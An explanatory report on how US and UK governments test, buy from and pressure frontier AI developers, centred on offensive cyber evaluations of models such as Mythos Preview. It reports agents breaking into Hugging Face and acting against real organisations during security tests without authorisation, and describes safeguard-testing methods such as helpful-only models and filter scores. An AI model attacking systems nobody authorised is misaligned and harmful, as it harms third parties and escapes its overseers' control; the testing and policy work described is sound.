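# Government testing and procurement as instruments for overseeing frontier AI developers

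## Governments as testers, customers and regulators of AI developers

Government oversight of frontier AI is how public authorities learn about, influence and sometimes halt the work of companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Most are American, and by December 2026 the US Congress had not passed a law setting conditions on how they test or release their models. Officials have relied instead on existing means. They test models by agreement with the developer, set terms when they buy AI, carry out the president's executive orders, and control exports.

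There is no agreed definition of a frontier model, and the wording used determines which models a rule or promise covers. In July 2023, seven companies made safety commitments to the White House that applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which was defined by systems including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed OpenAI could therefore release its best model without the commitments applying to it. Eight more companies signed that September, and the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Under the new wording, the commitments covered a company's best model even if it trailed the industry frontier.

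By June 2026 the federal government was using a much narrower measure, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass a cyber threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The benchmarking is classified, so developers have to ask the government whether their model passes.

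### Information, pressure and permission

Government "oversight" can mean obtaining information about a model, putting pressure on the company, or deciding whether the model may be released. In practice, a government can do one of these without the others. It may know a great deal about a model without having the power to stop its release, or have that power while knowing very little about the model.

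Testing mainly gives governments information. The first American testing agreements date from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, a new centre in the Commerce Department, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, do joint research on how to evaluate them, and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The institute had no leverage beyond this feedback, and the developers still decided whether to release a model. According to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, the same centre, since renamed CAISI, reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs to fit the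 Trump administration's directives.

Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before release, requires the developer's consent because an unreleased model sits on the company's own machines. Testers need no agreement to assess released open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). NIST reports that the American centre has assessed several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Once the weights are public, however, testers can warn people about a model but can no longer get it changed before it spreads.

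A government that buys AI can attach conditions to the sale, and a developer that wants the business has a reason to meet them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to buy only language models that keep to principles of "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. A developer can satisfy the neutrality condition by disclosing certain facts about its model, such as its evaluations, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the briefing paper for a January hearing. Purchasing rules can therefore also produce information, because the government can withhold money from developers that don't meet its conditions.

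Government contracts can bring a developer considerable money and prestige. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security lists agreements of May 2026 under which eight AI companies would put their systems on the Defense Department's classified networks. The government can also stop buying from a company, and during a dispute with the frontier developer Anthropic, the department tried to exclude it from defense contracts. This pressure affects only companies that sell to the government or hope to. A developer that can do without federal contracts may refuse the terms and release its model anyway.

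A government can require AI developers to get its permission only if it has legal authority to refuse. A president can direct agencies by executive order, but only within powers that the Constitution or Congress has granted. Trump did not try to stretch those powers in Order 14409, and its section on frontier models rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance (a rule that a model may not be released until the government has approved it). The government can already refuse permission for exports, since Congress has long allowed the Commerce Department to demand licences for exports of sensitive technology. In June 2026 the administration used this power to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

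The bills before Congress are good evidence that no broader power exists. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were seeking one, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) counted three serious federal bills that would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The European Union, by contrast, has already imposed binding obligations through its AI Act.

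The line between voluntary and mandatory review is less clear than the legal texts suggest. One of the December bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues, who are journalists, remark that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Their judgement is hard to reconcile with an order that disclaims preclearance, but it is plausible, because a company that has watched the government suspend a rival's model will probably not feel free to decline a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggested that members of Congress consider how the Anthropic suspension affects companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme.

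### The agencies

No single American office oversees AI developers. The work falls to bodies with quite different purposes, most of them older than the technology.

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and guidance, including a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.
- CAISI, a centre within NIST, tests American and foreign models and is the industry's main point of contact in the government.
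- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, sets the threshold for covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of services such as hospitals and utilities.
- The National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.
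- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls and decides on licences.
- The General Services Administration buys goods and services for federal agencies and has an agreement with CAISI on evaluating AI at the point of purchase.
- The Office of Management and Budget, in the White House, tells agencies how to apply the president's policies when they spend and buy.
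- The Defense Department buys AI for the armed forces. Since September 2025 it has used "Department of War" as a secondary name.
- UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the British government and has run joint tests with its American counterpart.

CAISI has been renamed twice, in line with changes in US politics. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an era. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although most documents from 2025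 and 2026 use the earlier initials. The law's coverage has not changed, because "super intelligence" for now takes the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

The centre's duties have changed less than its name. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre will make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack, biological misuse and chemical weapons. The security agencies are responsible for the classified cyber benchmarking under Order 14409. A developer may therefore deal with two sets of government testers, only one of which can discuss its methods publicly.

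### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

The present arrangements began on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and with one another. They also agreed to protect their model weights from theft and make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also lists four measures concerning public trust: developing ways to mark AI-generated content, reporting what models can and cannot do, researching harms to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined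 in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The signatories intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues tried to check from outside by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looking for evidence on each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Scores were lowest for security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

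The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so a firm with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero. Some of the eleven also hardly develop models at all. The 17% is therefore not proof that companies left their weights unguarded, but the exercise does establish that outsiders could not tell whether they had, eighteen months after the first companies signed. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which had no monitoring mechanism, and recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the type of company, and publicly verifiable.

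Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI, Order 14110, on his first day back in office, but he left in place the commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from companies. His administration has since taken other steps, including a December 2025 order against the patchwork of state AI laws. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Order 14409 describes the December order as protection from inconsistent and costly compliance.

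| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments |
| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| August 2024 | First US testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| January 2025 | Trump rescinds Order 14110 |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan; order on buying "neutral" models |
| December 2025 | Order against varying state AI laws |
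| March 2026 | White House framework for federal AI legislation |
| May 2026 | Three more testing agreements; eight companies on classified military networks |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409; Anthropic has to suspend a model |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| December 2026 | Developers face a 31 December deadline to hire outside auditors |

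The September 2026 accord returned to the method of 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it at the White House after several developers had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour in training and in use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator should assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems found.

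This is firmer than the 2023 text, which named no one to oversee those doing the checks. But the auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers gives a government office or the public a right to see the results. The accord also created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented the signatures as the industry accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

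Within days Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and build on the accord. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and they report to the president and the White House chief of staff. By 4 December the Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, which had previously been a moral undertaking with no deadline. Companies that sell to the government or need its export licences have their own reasons to comply on time.

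## Offensive cyber capability as the reason for oversight

Order 14409 singles out offensive cyber capability, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, either on its own or by helping a person. UK AISI has measured this capability since 2023. It became urgent for governments in April 2026, when Anthropic held back a model because of it and British testers confirmed that the model was more capable in this area than its predecessors.

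### Flaws, exploits and intrusions

An attack involves several kinds of work, and a model may do one well and another badly. Discovery means finding a vulnerability, an error in software that an outsider could misuse. Exploit development means writing code that takes advantage of a known vulnerability, for instance to crash a program or make it run an attacker's commands. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, treats the two separately because an attacker needs both and models have not improved equally at them. An intrusion is the whole operation of getting into a network, learning its layout, moving from machine to machine and taking control of the target. It can take a skilled person days or weeks.

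How much a person has to contribute also matters. A model that answers questions and corrects code can help a novice do the work of a junior professional, but the novice still has to choose the target and keep going when something fails. A model that acts alone needs only an instruction and a network connection, so one person can run many attacks at once. Real cases can fall between the two. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign whose operators had used its Claude models to automate 80–90% of the work.

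Government tests mostly measure what a model does alone. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that the institute grades its short tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. The lowest grade requires a technical background but little knowledge of security, "apprentice" tasks require one to three years' experience, "practitioner" tasks three to ten, and "expert" tasks more than ten. A model that solves apprentice tasks unaided can presumably give a novice help at that level. To measure this help directly, testers would have to watch novices work with and without the model.

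Defenders need the same skills as attackers. A company can't fix an error in its software until someone finds it, and a working exploit proves that the error is dangerous. Many companies also pay security firms to break into their networks and report how they did it, which is called penetration testing. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that frontier models had done a full year's worth of this work in under three weeks. The difference between attack and defence is whether the system's owner has agreed, which a model often can't check. A developer that trained its model to refuse all such work would also take a tool away from defenders.

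### Mythos Preview and the British tests

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a group of large technology and security companies under a programme called Project Glasswing, as Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune*. Anthropic feared that the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. The partners could use the model to look for flaws, with up to $100 million in credits.

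In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision to restrict access to the model. He noted that it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, according to the announcement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic Claude Mythos trial closed to the public*.

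Governments had reason to want an independent check on the developer's claim that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell, because such a claim also promotes the product. UK AISI had early access to the model and, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, could compare it directly with older models because it had been running the same tests for three years.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the institute used. In one, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

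These challenges test skills one at a time, so the institute also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

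Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it can attack industrial systems.

Neither test network had security staff or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

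A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covered a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview completed both ranges, so measured capability had risen a good deal without the launch of a new model.

The institute has since built three harder ranges with basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. It published results on them on 8 December 2026 in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 is the successor that Anthropic launched in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* gives the number of completed attacks on the "Doing Life" range.

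| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos 5 | Doing Life | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life | 3 of 10 |

One model succeeded twice and the other three times, but ten attempts are too few to rank them. Kimi also completed a more difficult version of Doing Life once, and neither model completed the hardest range. The results weaken the objection that models succeed only on unprotected networks, although antivirus software provides much less protection than a staffed security team.

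The institute also measures the pace of progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

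These estimates are least certain for the best models. Only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can no longer measure the upper limit of its ability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons at 50% reliability have doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, but such estimates also depend on how much computing the testers allow. In that study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it retried its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens.

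### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, discovered an intruder in part of its systems. The intruder was an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. Hugging Face said the agent had carried out the entire intrusion and had reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials (Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*). The company found no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. OpenAI then disclosed that the agent belonged to it and had acted on its own during security testing (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*).

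*AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) later described a larger intrusion, in which the agents began probing Hugging Face on 13 May, two months before the July attack. It reported that at least 1,200 agents took part, running a research model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. These figures come from a small news site and are hard to reconcile with the "limited" access that Hugging Face first described, though companies often learn more about a break-in as they investigate it.

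Other testers lost control of their experiments too. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that Irregular, a firm that builds imitation networks for testing models, found that some of these networks had a live internet connection while it was testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder compromises a supplier to reach its customers. In the institute's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

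Restricting the release of these models would not have prevented the incidents. No criminal had obtained a model, and the harm came from tests meant to reveal the danger. Hugging Face's disclosure came a month after Order 14409, so it can't explain the order. Mythos Preview is the more likely cause. The testing incidents explain why the September accord includes a request for companies to monitor models during training as well as in use.

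People were also misusing agents. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) described a campaign against more than 1,200 websites, in which some break-ins cost about $50 each.

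### The head-start argument

The case for giving a government access to a model before its release depends on four premises:

1. The capability is real, meaning that models can do serious damage to actual systems.
2. Releasing a model spreads the capability to people who would misuse it.
3. Defenders who get a head start can use it to repair their systems.
4. A government can use that head start better than the developer can alone.

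A developer that accepts that the danger is real can delay a release and alert defenders on its own, as Anthropic did. Therefore, only the premise about government gives a reason to involve officials.

The evidence for real offensive cyber capability is strongest in exploit development. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who said the two models were equally good were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

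The evidence that Mythos Preview is better at discovering vulnerabilities is mixed. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a code library that people had already checked very thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The library's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, both of which save human time.

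Criminals may not use a cyber capability even when it exists. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in September that attackers had little need for AI-discovered flaws because years-old ones still worked. Sanabria also expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job, and the campaign reported in October looks like the start of that. So many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed that month that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. More disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and Lambert thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working".

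### How quickly open-weight models follow

How far a release spreads offensive cyber capability depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block requests, ban users and withdraw the model. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did, and sceptics point out that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. A developer that releases open weights permanently gives up these controls, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. UK AISI did not have to modify Kimi K3.1 Pro to get it to attack the institute's ranges. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

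Holding back a closed model therefore only delays the spread of the capability, by as long as it takes an open-weight model to catch up. Estimates of the lag agree fairly well:

- UK AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.
- NIST reports that CAISI found the cyber ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February.
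- Epoch AI's figure for October was 6 to 7 months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, as Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported.
- Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.

A single benchmark is a poor guide to the lag. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and small differences between them are not very informative. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit development, GLM-5.3 trailed both American models.

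Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, however, trailed the leading US models in a joint British and American test, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The test was in July, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months later.

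It is also unclear whether open-weight models lag more in hacking than in other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months in general ability, shorter than its figure for cyber. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 point the other way, since the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that restricting the best closed models no longer keeps their cyber capabilities from attackers. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) had urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. UK AISI accepts that open-weight models lag the best closed models only briefly, but it treats the lag as time for defenders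 to prepare with the closed models before attackers have anything as good. Z.ai seems to have reasoned similarly, since it first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

### Whether months are enough to patch

Months are enough time for a software maker to fix a flaw it knows about. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to look for flaws and rated it as good as elite security researchers. But a fix protects people only once they install it, and publishing it lets attackers study the change and work out what the flaw was.

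Studying a security patch to build an exploit used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic tested how much of that expertise Mythos Preview could replace by giving the model recent patches. The model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, and from 21 patches for the core of Windows it built eight that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The first proof of concept for Windows took 31 minutes and the slowest of the eight exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

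Open-weight models can now write working exploits as well. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Even users who install every update on the day it arrives would have been exposed. Attackers are also moving quickly. According to Digital Today's report on Google's security research, they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, within 20 hours of its disclosure, and one in another program, Marimo, in under ten hours.

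Many organisations take far longer than that to update. Their staff have to test a patch in case it crashes something, and installing it may mean shutting a system down. According to Axios, most attacks already use known vulnerabilities that the victim hasn't patched. Defenders have to patch every vulnerability because an attacker needs only one.

A head start of months is therefore enough for well-maintained software that updates itself, provided that its maker ships each fix as soon as the change becomes public. It is not enough for hospitals, factories and small firms with old equipment. Anthropic conceded in its announcement that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years. A head start still helps, because the next open-weight model can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed, but each stronger model will probably find more.

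### What a government adds

Governments are arguably better placed than developers to check models' offensive cyber capabilities. A developer has commercial reasons to exaggerate what its model can do or to play down the danger, and it can't easily run private tests on its rivals' unreleased models. UK AISI can test competing companies' models in the same way, and security agencies can compare the results with what they know about real attackers. Governments also deal with organisations that AI developers are unlikely to contact, including hospitals and utilities, which tend to install patches late.

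It is harder to show that governments make better use of the time itself. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners, and those companies repaired their own code. A government can't write most of the patches because it doesn't own the software. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs. This advice is sensible, but giving it didn't require early access to a model. Early access would matter more if officials used it to find flaws in particular public systems and get them fixed before the model's release.

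Government access also carries risks. The NSA, which decides which models pass the classified threshold, gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign systems, so it has a reason to keep some security flaws secret. UK AISI's incident is evidence that official testers can lose control of a model too. The argument from offensive cyber capability therefore supports independent testing before release more strongly than letting officials decide how long to delay a release.

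### Why cyber came before biology and loss of control

Developers and governments also worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon or that people could lose control of an AI system. Hacking came first partly because the harm had already begun. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report identifies cybersecurity as the area with the strongest evidence of real-world harm from AI.

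Hacking ability is also unusually easy to test. A model either retrieves the flag or doesn't, and testers can rebuild a simulated network and run the attack again. Nobody can responsibly test a biological weapon from beginning to end, so testers have to use substitutes. CAISI, for example, checked how many sensitive biological questions GLM-5.2's safeguards would block. That measures whether the model will answer, not how much its answers would help someone in a laboratory.

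A few months' warning lets a software company issue a patch, but it gives much less protection against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. If a model made biological weapons easy to build, the safer course would be to withhold that ability indefinitely. A government would need power over releases to do this, and the US government largely lacks it. A short voluntary review is therefore much better suited to hacking than to biological weapons.

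Politics probably helped make cyber capability the reason for oversight. An administration that had dropped "safety" from its testing centre's name could still treat hacking as a matter of national security and give the work to agencies that already existed for it. Anthropic also linked the new capabilities to national security in April, when it called them another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI.

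The Hugging Face break-in was as much a loss of control as a hack, since OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. A cyber threshold may well catch such a model, because breaking into other systems requires some hacking skill. It would miss a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens but mediocre hacking skill.

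## How a government tests a model before release

In a government's pre-deployment test, staff from a public body such as CAISI or UK AISI examine what the model could do in the wrong hands and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures, such as refusal training and filters, to stop users from drawing on a model's dangerous abilities.

Developers test their own models too, usually for longer and with more knowledge of how the models work. But a developer chooses which tests to run, when to stop and what to publish. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists external evaluations separately from the company's own research. It names the evaluators as UK AISI, CAISI and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do.

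A commercial audit also brings in an outsider, but the company hires and pays the auditor, who typically checks whether the company has followed a standard or its own policies. A company could pass such an audit without anyone testing whether its model can break into a computer.

Testers who wait until after release can examine the finished product, including its filters and account bans, and have no launch date to meet. But criminals can look for the same flaws at the same time.

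### What the agreements promise

The government first needs the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI theirs in the August 2024 memoranda. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes these memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could go back on its promise to share models without breaking the law.

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI involve more of the government. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. These agencies also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

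NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements" and to show the government how American AI compares with foreign AI. It did not mention in either announcement a minimum testing period, a duty to fix what testers find, a duty to publish the results, or a government right to delay a release. Under the announced terms, a developer could keep its promise by giving CAISI a model only three days before launch.

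UK AISI also depends on goodwill, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models and would need new legislation to get one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Britain had not announced mandatory testing by August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In October the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

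The institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary. Its work with Google DeepMind also comes under a broader deal, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In it, Google DeepMind agrees to deepen its work with UK AISI. The government also obtained priority access for British scientists to the company's research tools, including AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. Testing is therefore part of a relationship from which Britain also wants scientific and economic benefits.

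The British and American governments agreed early on to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. That cooperation is not guaranteed. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. British access returned only after 17 days.

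### Levels of access

An agreement to share a model doesn't always specify how much access testers will get. At the lowest level, they use the same interface as customers, but before release. If the model refuses to write an exploit, they can't tell whether it is unable to or its safeguards are preventing it. Testing a version without safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only", lets them distinguish the two.

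| What the developer provides | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Early use of the ordinary interface | How the product will treat its users |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers | Why a model or an automated monitor reached its decision |
| Internal documents | Which requests the developer forbids and which weaknesses it already knows about |
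| Live filter scores, or single protections switched off | Which protection stopped an attack |

Both institutes have had far more access to models than ordinary users get. NIST reports that developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and the reasoning traces of the models that monitor users for biological misuse in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, along with documents on its safeguard design. Anthropic also showed testers the scores its filters gave each attempted attack, so they could tell which changes brought them closer to success.

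"Safeguards removed" can mean different things. In 2026, CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the filters around the models off but their refusal training still in place, a distinction that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) makes explicit. A model tested this way can still decline a task, which lowers its score.

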